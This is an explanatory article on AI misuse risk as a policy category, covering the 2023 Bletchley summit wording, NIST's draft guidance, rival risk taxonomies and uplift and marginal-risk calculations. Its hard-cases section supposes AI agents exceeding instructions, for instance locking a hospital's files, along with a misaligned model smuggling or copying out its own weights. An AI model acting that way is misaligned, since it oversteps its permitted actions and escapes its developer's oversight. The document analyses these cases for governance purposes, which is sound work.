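# AI misuse risk as a policy category: biological and cyber attacks, dangerous technologies and critical systems

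## What misuse risk means and where the category came from

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Governments and AI companies treat it as a separate category from the risk that a system fails by accident or escapes its operators' control, and they have built tests, company policies and laws around it. The category's best-known wording dates from October 2023, when the British government was preparing the first global summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park.

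The wording comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the event. Officials described misuse risks by example, as cases in which "a bad actor is aided by new AI capabilities". The four harms they named were biological attacks, cyber attacks, the "development of dangerous technologies" and interference with critical systems. They said that, unchecked, such misuse could cause significant harm and loss of life.

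The words "for example" near the start of the sentence mean that the category can include more than the four kinds of harm listed. The sentence wasn't drafted as a legal definition, but almost every phrase in it involves a choice about what to count.

### Reading the 2023 wording

A "bad actor," or "threat actor" as security analysts usually say, is anyone who intends harm, such as a lone extremist, a gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom, or a government's sabotage unit. Someone who seeks a chatbot's advice in order to crash a pumping station is a threat actor even if the attempt fails, but an engineer who crashes the station by accident because he trusted the same advice is not.

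Read literally, the phrase covers states as well as individuals, but elsewhere in the briefing the UK government wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors", and the talks seem to have followed that narrower meaning. Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the difference in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. He wrote that people in Washington who worried about AI and cybersecurity worried a good deal about China, from the theft of AI laboratories' secrets to industrial espionage, while the discussion of cyber attacks at Bletchley appeared to cover only non-state groups. Britain had invited China, and a quarrel between rival states would have been awkward. Biological weapons were easier to discuss because nearly every country in the room had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. The emphasis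 on non-state actors therefore probably owes something to the guest list as well as to any analysis of who is dangerous. The distinction also matters for the evidence, because a state weapons programme already employs specialists, and a model that would transform what an amateur can do may add little to it.

"Aided" means that the person commits the act and the AI system helps. The word means little unless the person would otherwise have lacked that help. "Uplift" is analysts' term for how much more a threat actor can do with an AI system than without it. Suppose a hundred people with no training look for the flaw in a practice program, and ten find it with only a search engine. If twenty-five of a similar hundred find it when they can also consult a chatbot, the uplift is fifteen percentage points. A related term, "marginal risk", means the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including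 older models, already allow. A chatbot may give a novice plenty of uplift over working unaided but add no marginal risk if an equally helpful older model is already free to download.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes three ways a model can help someone do harm. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. A model can offer a new method of doing harm, make someone better at an existing method, or enable people to take part who could not have done so before. The institute also cautioned that public harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The rest may require equipment, a means of distribution or work in the physical world. A threat actor may also already have tools better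 suited to the purpose than any chatbot.

The British sentence sets no minimum for the aid, so read literally it covers a spelling checker used to write a fraudulent email. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, also issued in October 2023, set a threshold by including among its models of concern those capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. How much counts as substantial is an empirical question, and most of the work on misuse since 2023 has tried to answer it.

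The phrase "new AI capabilities" ties the category to the most advanced AI. The summit's subject was frontier AI, which the UK government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The obvious example at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the models it covers change over time. By late 2026 GPT-4 is several generations old and no longer qualifies, though it could presumably still help with anything harmful it could help with in 2023. The word "new" also excludes harms that people have long caused with ordinary software.

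Officials included some "narrow" AI as well as general-purpose models. Narrow systems are built for a single task or a small set of tasks, and officials included those with dangerous capabilities. A model that works only on biological data might qualify. They said they did this because nobody could know in advance how general the riskiest systems would be.

### Why four unlike harms share a heading

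The list mixes different kinds of items. Biological and cyber attacks are methods, critical systems such as power and water supply are targets, and "development of dangerous technologies" is a stage of preparation that may come long before any attack. As a result, the items overlap. A hacker who shuts down a waterworks, for example, has both carried out a cyber attack and interfered with a critical system. Chemical weapons are not listed separately and fall under dangerous technologies.

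The UK government said it wanted to select the small set of harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier", plus a few that very specific narrow systems might cause. All four items could also kill people, unlike harms such as plagiarism or petty fraud.

They also share the practical problem of dual use, where the same ability serves legitimate and harmful ends. A bank's security team needs software that finds weaknesses in code so it can repair them, but a thief can use the same software to break in. A model that can explain how a virus infects cells is useful to a vaccine researcher as well as to an attacker. Developers who remove such abilities lose the benefits along with the danger. Since one general-purpose model may have abilities relevant to all four harms, a single company's decisions about testing and access can affect all of them, which gives governments a good reason to group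 the harms when deciding whom to consult.

It is a weaker reason for combining the evidence on biological and cyber attacks. A biological attack requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, while some cyber attacks require only a computer and a connection. A finding that a model helps novices break into a test network is almost no evidence of whether it would help them grow a pathogen. Reassuring results in one field don't apply to the other either.

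### What the summit left to other forums

The briefing paired misuse with one other category, loss of control, which covers risks from advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. Misuse risks begin with a person's purpose, while loss-of-control risks begin with what the system itself does. The exact boundary between the two is disputed.

The UK government judged that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy were the best places to address other harms, including misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, which may cause job losses. It pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It said it wanted to avoid duplicating that work, and denied that it was playing the harms down.

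Bias and job losses clearly fall outside misuse, since they usually need no ill will. Misinformation is harder to classify, because a propaganda office that uses a chatbot to flood an election with invented stories is deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and some two dozen co-authors included it in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the category's main forerunner. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security, and put automated propaganda under political security. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more widely available, to make new ones possible, and to change the typical character of attacks. The 2023 wording keeps much of that reasoning but leaves out political security.

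The division of labour drew criticism immediately. CSIS reported that many civil society groups saw the narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety, and that most of the groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the opening day, asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is not also existential for an older person. The summit did not keep strictly to its two categories. One roundtable covered crime, election disruption and inequality, and another, on national policy, listed misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms together.

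### What the Bletchley roundtable concluded

On 1 November 2023, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the opening roundtable of the AI Safety Summit, which was about misuse. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussion in a page of bullet points, alongside summaries of the other roundtables. British officials discussed each summary with the roundtable's chair. The UK published the collection as host of the summit and stated that it was not UK policy.

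The participants concluded that GPT-4 and equivalent models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks, and the summary mentioned cyber attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. They were more certain that the risks would grow, because frontier systems were very likely to become more capable, more accurate and easier for bad actors to access. They called the risks to the public significant and wanted governments, companies and researchers to act urgently, especially on testing.

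Participants also discussed safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malicious software, scan conversations for signs that someone is preparing an attack, or limit the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked. Participants concluded that companies had begun to put some of these safeguards in place and that government action needed to complement them. At the next roundtable, on unpredictable advances, participants singled out models that anyone can download, because a developer who discovers a dangerous capability after releasing such a model cannot recall it.

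These summaries are good evidence of what a well-placed group of people believed in November 2023, but they do little to show whether those beliefs were right. The published text cites no experiment or incident to support the word "slightly", and it does not distinguish help with a phishing email from help with a pathogen, though the two may have been very different even then. The participants conceded that they were only beginning to understand how the models worked.

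### The American definition

The U.S. AI Safety Institute came closer to a formal definition. The glossary of its guidance, NIST AI 800-1, defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and its magnitude. The simplest composite is the product of the two, or expected harm. An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and would kill ten thousand people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a crime that kills ten people every year. Few governments would find the two equally alarming, but calculating expected harm at least makes it possible to compare harms as different as the four on the British list.

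Because the definition includes probability, a model's abilities alone don't determine its misuse risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute stressed that the risk also depends on what malicious people want, what resources they have, how companies build models into products, and how well society defends itself. A very capable model could pose less risk when there are few motivated attackers and strong defences than a weaker model would in worse conditions.

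The American draft covers a wider range of harms than the British text. Alongside weapons and cyber attacks, the institute included child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, harms that were already happening. But the draft covers a narrower range of systems. It applies to "dual-use foundation models", which are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings a model learns in training) that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards. Smaller specialised models are excluded, although the institute acknowledged in a footnote that people can misuse many of those too.

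Later definitions have kept the core of the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for comparing companies' risk limits, uses the term for cases where a person does harm with an AI system's help. It omits the word "deliberately", but its examples, cyber offence and biological weapons development, would be hard to do by accident. It also makes expected harm the basic quantity for misuse limits. In November 2026, NIST announced a report on AI incidents in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which still listed misuse separately from malfunction and unintended actions.

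The guidance is voluntary and remains unfinished. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the instruments on which it was based. NIST (2026) still listed the second draft among its current drafts on 2 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

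The institute's name has also changed. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST's centre for the subject is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the centre published a new draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027.

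## How misuse is separated from accidents and loss of control

Most schemes for sorting AI risks start with whether a person intended the harm. Intended harm counts as misuse, and the rest goes under other headings, such as accident, malfunction or loss of control. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use from its definition of misuse.

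Whether something counts as misuse depends on the user's intent and on what counts as harm, and people can dispute both. Anderljung and Hazell listed the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition against the Uyghurs as misuse, but the officials who bought those systems presumably regard them as policing. Anderljung and Hazell conceded that misuse is a "contentious and political concept" and tried to keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

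### Four ways of dividing the risks

The UK government did not present its two 2023 risk categories, misuse and loss of control, as a complete list. Its briefing described AI safety in general as preventing both deliberate and accidental harms, and a discussion paper released before the summit also covered societal harms, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

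Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents missed a great deal. They added "structure", meaning the incentives and pressures under which people act. Their example was the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly or not at all, which on one account helped to bring on and widen the First World War. Historians still dispute this, but the example fits neither misuse nor accident, because the railways were used and worked as intended.

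Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated misuse, accident and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while preventing an accident means making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would barely reduce it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, groups risks by which precautions work against them. It describes misuse as a user's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In "misalignment", the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while in "mistakes" it does so unknowingly. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one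 at fault.

"Knowingly" has a broad technical meaning here, covering any harm that could be predicted from information in the system or its training process, even if the system can't put that information into words. A lending model that has learned to mark down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake, because it had no information about the funeral.

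The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside faulty code and invented facts. Its malicious-use chapter covers cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, and manipulation. Some of the manipulation it describes involves no malice. For example, companies that design companion apps to hold users' attention can unintentionally make people dependent on the apps.

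| Scheme | Categories | What counts as misuse | Where a system that acts against people's wishes belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Misuse; loss of control | New AI capabilities aid a bad actor | Loss of control |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse; accident; structure | People use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | A user deliberately causes harm against the developer's wishes | Misalignment if it "knows" of the harm, otherwise mistakes |
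| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | People deliberately use AI to cause harm, including by scams and manipulation | Malfunctions |

The categories can overlap, as both the DeepMind paper and the international report acknowledge, but they still help a developer choose precautions. If the user is the adversary, the developer can refuse the user's requests, monitor the account or block it. Vetting users does little good if the system itself is the adversary, so the developer has to train the model differently or limit what it can access.

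Precautions against one danger can also make the other worse. A model that does what its user wants is less likely to act against people's wishes, but it is also more useful to a criminal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It also argues that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance is especially important in the meantime.

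### Hard cases

Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to lock one company's files, and the agent also locks a hospital's. The attack he ordered is misuse in all four schemes. The attack on the hospital looks like loss of control in the British scheme, an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, and a malfunction in the international report's. In DeepMind's scheme, it is a mistake if the agent misidentified the hospital's computers as the company's, and misalignment if the agent could tell them apart and attacked anyway.

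Read literally, DeepMind's definitions also make the first attack both misuse and misalignment if the model recognises that its developer forbids the extortion and helps anyway, because it is then knowingly causing harm against the developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues accept that the categories can overlap, and they recommend combining the precautions for each area involved. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights, the model's trained parameters, out of the company. The extortionist is answerable for the attack he ordered and arguably for anything the agent did beyond it, since he started the agent, but the developer would still have to explain why its agent went further than he asked. Closing his account beforehand would have prevented both attacks, but it would not stop an agent from exceeding an honest customer's instructions in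 the same way.

A careless user means no harm. A hospital administrator might, for example, give an agent full control of the patient records to save time, never check its work, and later find a year of files missing. The British categories have no obvious place for this, because there is no bad actor and the system need not be especially advanced. In the international report's terms it is a malfunction, and in DeepMind's it is a mistake unless the agent "knew" better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call it an accident, although gross recklessness could count as misuse under their phrase about using AI in "an unethical manner".

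Calling something an accident doesn't settle who is to blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that the word "accident" often does imply blame when a product fails. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing.

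Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system, and that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. This was not misuse, because nobody wanted a crash. Better engineering, regulation or legal liability might have helped, but checking the engineers for malicious intent would not have.

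A scientist might use AI to study how a disease spreads and publish results that would also help someone trying to spread it. She does not intend harm, so her work is not misuse under any of the schemes. Misuse begins when somebody else uses AI with harmful intent. If that person needs only her paper and no AI system, the attack also falls outside DeepMind's definition, even though AI helped make it possible. If an AI system doing original research produces a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, DeepMind's researchers class that as a mistake. They consider this one of the two settings in which a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm.

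The attacker is responsible for the attack, but the most useful precautions may involve scientists whose research could be misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that people who worry about misuse favour reviewing AI research before publication. They also treated the easy spread of dual-use abilities as a structural question. Anderljung and Hazell suggested that researchers might withhold some AI discoveries and that, in extreme cases, governments might impose secrecy orders on patents. These measures restrict people who have done nothing wrong, so they are hard to defend unless the potential harm is large.

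States are the hardest actors to classify. The British wording could cover them, but the summit focused on non-state groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes state-associated hackers under malicious use. An army's lawful use of AI in war fits that heading less easily, because the army intends harm but would deny acting from malice. Anderljung and Hazell counted state surveillance and some uses of autonomous weapons as misuse.

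Under DeepMind's definition, whether a use counts as misuse depends on the developer's wishes. If a spy service opens accounts under false names and breaks the company's rules, that is misuse. If an army trains its own model to choose targets, or buys one from a company that agreed to this use, it is not acting against the developer's wishes, so the definition doesn't apply, however many people die. The definition suits a company deciding how to protect its products much better than it would suit a government or an arms-control negotiator.

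Some of the danger from states involves no misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI might help one nuclear power track another's missiles and submarines. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might then escalate first in a crisis, and the fighting might not involve AI. A company's safeguards would not prevent this. Agreements between states might, but no world authority exists to enforce them. Governments can also limit what their rivals obtain, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China, partly because of surveillance and human rights abuses.

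Shah and colleagues include model theft under misuse because of what a thief could do next, even though the theft is not itself a harmful use of the model. Someone who has a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards and use it without the developer monitoring them. The other three schemes would also count a harmful use of the stolen model as misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's advice to change a malicious person's access covers the theft itself. If the model copied itself out of the company with no human thief, the event would instead be classed as misalignment, loss of control or malfunction. The main precaution would hardly change, however. DeepMind's researchers want few employees to be able to access the weights on their own, which should help against an outside thief, a corrupt insider and a misaligned model.

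### Which harms the category selects

The choice of categories also affects which harms get attention. In an open letter to the prime minister, more than 100 civil society organisations objected that the British government's 2023 AI summit dwelt on speculative risks rather than present ones and had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI (reported in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* gives examples of present risks from civil society participants at the summit: software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration, security and schools.

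A definition based on intent would exclude most of these harms, because an official who installs a faulty benefits system usually wants it to work. But the criticism also applies to deliberate harms that the British list did not name. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. DeepMind's researchers, who write mainly about catastrophes, acknowledged in 2025 that most publicly known misuse involved manipulating information, such as impersonating people in scam calls.

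The evidence is also better for some everyday harms. The international report describes robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but it lacks good figures on how common the harm is, partly because embarrassed victims don't report it. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also finds that evidence and severity differ across the main frontier risks. An official who ranked harms only by the number of confirmed victims would put fraud and fake sexual images well above biological attacks.

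Shah and colleagues argued that society cannot wait for the most severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. Society can count frauds, try out defences and adjust, but it may not have that opportunity with an epidemic that someone started on purpose. Shah and colleagues said that other risks were important too, but left them out because severe risks need a different approach. They left out mistakes because they expected ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe accidents, whereas a person who means harm will look for whatever the engineers overlooked.

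Defenders of the narrow scope also point to gaps in existing institutions. The British government had left bias, misinformation and job losses to existing forums and domestic policy, and DeepMind's researchers gave a reason why catastrophic misuse might need something new. Police, courts and armies are fairly good at preventing severe deliberate harm today, partly because they can catch or deter the people involved. But AI might make attackers harder to detect and let one person do work that used to require many willing helpers, and defences take time to adapt.

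The argument from severity is stronger than the argument from institutions. A forum can exist without doing much, and the civil society participants wanted regulation because they thought existing protection was inadequate. British officials also did not always draw the line so firmly. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit, told a House of Commons committee that they also saw bias, discrimination and electoral interference as dimensions of safety.

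The British government redrew the boundary in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A UK government (2025) letter to a parliamentary committee listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

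The new remit partly meets the critics' objections, because it covers common crimes as well as possible catastrophes. But it excludes bias more explicitly than before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the experts who voiced concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change.

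### Intent and capability

A definition based on intent is hard to apply because developers rarely know what their users intend. Anderljung and Hazell gave the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which the network's own security staff might also ask. Similarly, a fraudulent email can look much like a marketing email.

Courts can examine intent after a crime, using evidence of what the person did. A developer has to decide before any harm occurs, so it tends to restrict what the model will do for all users. Societies already restrict some other technologies this way. Manufacturers program some drones to stop at virtual boundaries whoever is flying them, and governments restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell called such restrictions a blunt tool, but thought them justified for AI capabilities when other measures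 fall short, the potential harm is high, and a sufficiently targeted restriction is available.

They also proposed a way to weigh the costs. In simplified form, for a filter that blocks every request it flags, it comes to this:

harm prevented ÷ value lost = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use) × (share of misuses blocked ÷ share of legitimate uses blocked)

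Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones. The filter is worth having only if the harm from the average malicious request would be more than about 555 times the benefit of the average legitimate one. Help with a biological weapon might easily meet that condition, but help with a misleading advertisement probably would not. Severe enough harm can therefore justify a rule that mostly inconveniences innocent people.

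Developers can reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users by looking at behaviour over time. One question about breaking into a network is weak evidence of harmful intent, but a long series of suspicious requests is stronger, and Anderljung and Hazell suggested investigating or restricting users who make them. A developer can also give vetted professionals access it denies to everyone else. Both methods rely on clues to intent, so a patient attacker or one with false credentials may still get through.

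Tests of the models themselves measure capability, not intent. Shah and colleagues set capability thresholds at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools, and then test whether the model has reached that point. How much can be inferred about the risk from a test result depends largely on assumptions about who might use the model, what they want and what else they need.

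## How AI help is traced to harm and tested

Analysts can check those assumptions more easily once they break the harm into a chain of tasks. Someone who wants to hold a factory to ransom has to choose it, find a weakness in its computers, obtain software that exploits the weakness, run the software unnoticed and collect the money. A model might help a great deal with the software but hardly at all with collecting the money.

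If every task in a plan has to succeed, the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances of each task, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For example, if an attacker without AI completes the four tasks of a hypothetical plan 50%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the time, the whole plan works 1% of the time. A model that raises the attacker's chance at the second task to 40% doubles the chance of overall success to 2%. A model that makes success at the first task certain has the same effect, but a better model could not help further with that task, and 98% of attempts would still fail at one of the other three.

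For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, focus particularly on "bottleneck capabilities", the abilities that do most to determine whether a harm can happen. Even great skill at a task that never held attackers back would add little to the risk.

The arithmetic simplifies real attacks. Attackers who fail at one task may try again or find a way around it, and an AI agent that carries out several tasks in a row may spare them from recruiting a specialist for each. The real risk also depends on existing protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that some of these, such as controls on dual-use physical materials, may affect it much more than the model does.

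### From forecast to measurement

The institute's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, bases its procedure for estimating misuse risk on such chains. The procedure begins before the developer trains the model.

The developer starts by forecasting what the model will be able to do. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer studies "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. Weaker models are also informative, since a misuse that already occurs with one deserves early attention in a stronger model. The forecasts are rough because more data and computing power tend to improve a model, but their effect on any particular dangerous ability is uncertain. The institute therefore suggested that developers with doubtful forecasts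 test more often during training.

The developer then writes a list of threat profiles, which companies often call threat models. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, how the model's expected abilities would affect each task, and the harm that would follow. A single ability may need several profiles because, for instance, a criminal organisation and a government might both want a model that finds flaws in software but use it in different ways. The institute recommended drawing on real cases and expert opinion, and adding profiles as research reveals new kinds of misuse.

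A written profile gives outsiders something specific to correct. A biologist can point out that it omits the hardest task, or a police officer that attackers don't behave as it describes. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

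For each profile, the developer next estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It considers how many such people there may be, what they want, what other tools they have, what physical obstacles they face and how well prepared society is. The institute asked for numbers as well as descriptions "if possible", but did not say how to produce them. In comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, had asked for advice on who should make the estimates and how to combine them. They also thought such estimates were still too unreliable to settle whether a developer should release a model.

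The developer measures what the model can do only after this. It can begin with quick automated tests, which may be enough to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, it moves on to slower, more precise tests. It tests during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product, and compares the results with what people have actually done with the proxy models. Starting with the profiles helps because a team that starts with whatever test is available may get a very precise score for a task that no attacker needs.

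### A formula for expected harm

The likelihood and impact of a misuse can be broken down into four quantities:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each tries once every ten years on average. That gives 100 attempts a year. If 1% succeed and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

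A new model then makes the attack look feasible to another 500 people and raises the success rate to 2%. There are now 150 attempts a year, three of which succeed, so the expected harm is $30 million. The model's marginal risk is the difference, $20 million a year.

| Invented case | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Probability of success | Damage per success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
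| Without the model | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| More actors only | 1,500 | 0.1 | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| Higher success rate only | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2% | $10 million | $20 million |
| With the model | 1,500 | 0.1 | 2% | $10 million | $30 million |

Alone, the 500 newcomers would add $5 million and the doubled success rate would add $10 million. Together they add $20 million, because the newcomers also succeed at the higher rate. A laboratory experiment could detect the doubled success rate but not the newcomers, so an analyst who relied only on the experiment would put the marginal risk at $10 million, half its true value.

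Averages can also mislead. Suppose the original 1,000 people are 900 amateurs who never succeed and 100 professionals who succeed one time in ten. The average success rate is still 1%. A model that adds one percentage point to the amateurs' chances causes 0.9 extra successes a year, while one that adds a point to the professionals' chances causes only 0.1. But the professionals might do far more damage each time. Doing the calculation for each threat profile and adding up the results is therefore safer than doing it once for everybody.

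### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that the total, or absolute, risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Comparisons are easier to make. In the invented example, someone who rejects the $10 million damage figure can still accept that the model triples the harm.

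Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that research on the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, often failed to compare the risk with and without the model. They wanted each study to identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions.

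Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In the debate over biological weapons, for example, one study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information was available on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't establish by itself that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, it doesn't establish that the added risk is small, although people sometimes cite Kapoor and colleagues' argument as if it did.

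Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use AI too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and share the adapted models with others who had no special skill.

Such judgements can go out of date quickly. The judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on model improvements not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, some developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a "high" level of cyber risk, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

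Later work mostly accepted that marginal risk was worth measuring but argued about the baseline to measure it against. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 covers only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agreed that considering marginal risk helps keep precautions in proportion, but warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, it grows to about 2.6 times its original level, though no single release looks alarming compared with the one before.

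Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separated two baselines that developers tend to mix up. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the earlier invented example, suppose a rival's model had already raised the number of actors to 1,400 and the success rate to 1.9%. Expected harm before the new release would be $26.6 million, and the release would add only $3.4 million. Against the pre-AI baseline, the added risk would still be $20 million. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the smaller one would not know that expected harm had tripled since the pre-AI baseline.

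OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other companies' open-weight models did about as well. Compared with those models, the release seemed to add little. The comparison with human experts is less reassuring, because the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how experts would do.

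The baseline can also affect a company's precautions. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 companies and research organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a company might relax its precautions if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict precautions on one model do little good when an equally capable model lacks them.

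Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could know this. A company struggles to assess even its own model and safeguards, and it would have to assess a rival's from the outside. Two models with different strengths might also be more dangerous together than either alone. A single careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards at once. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

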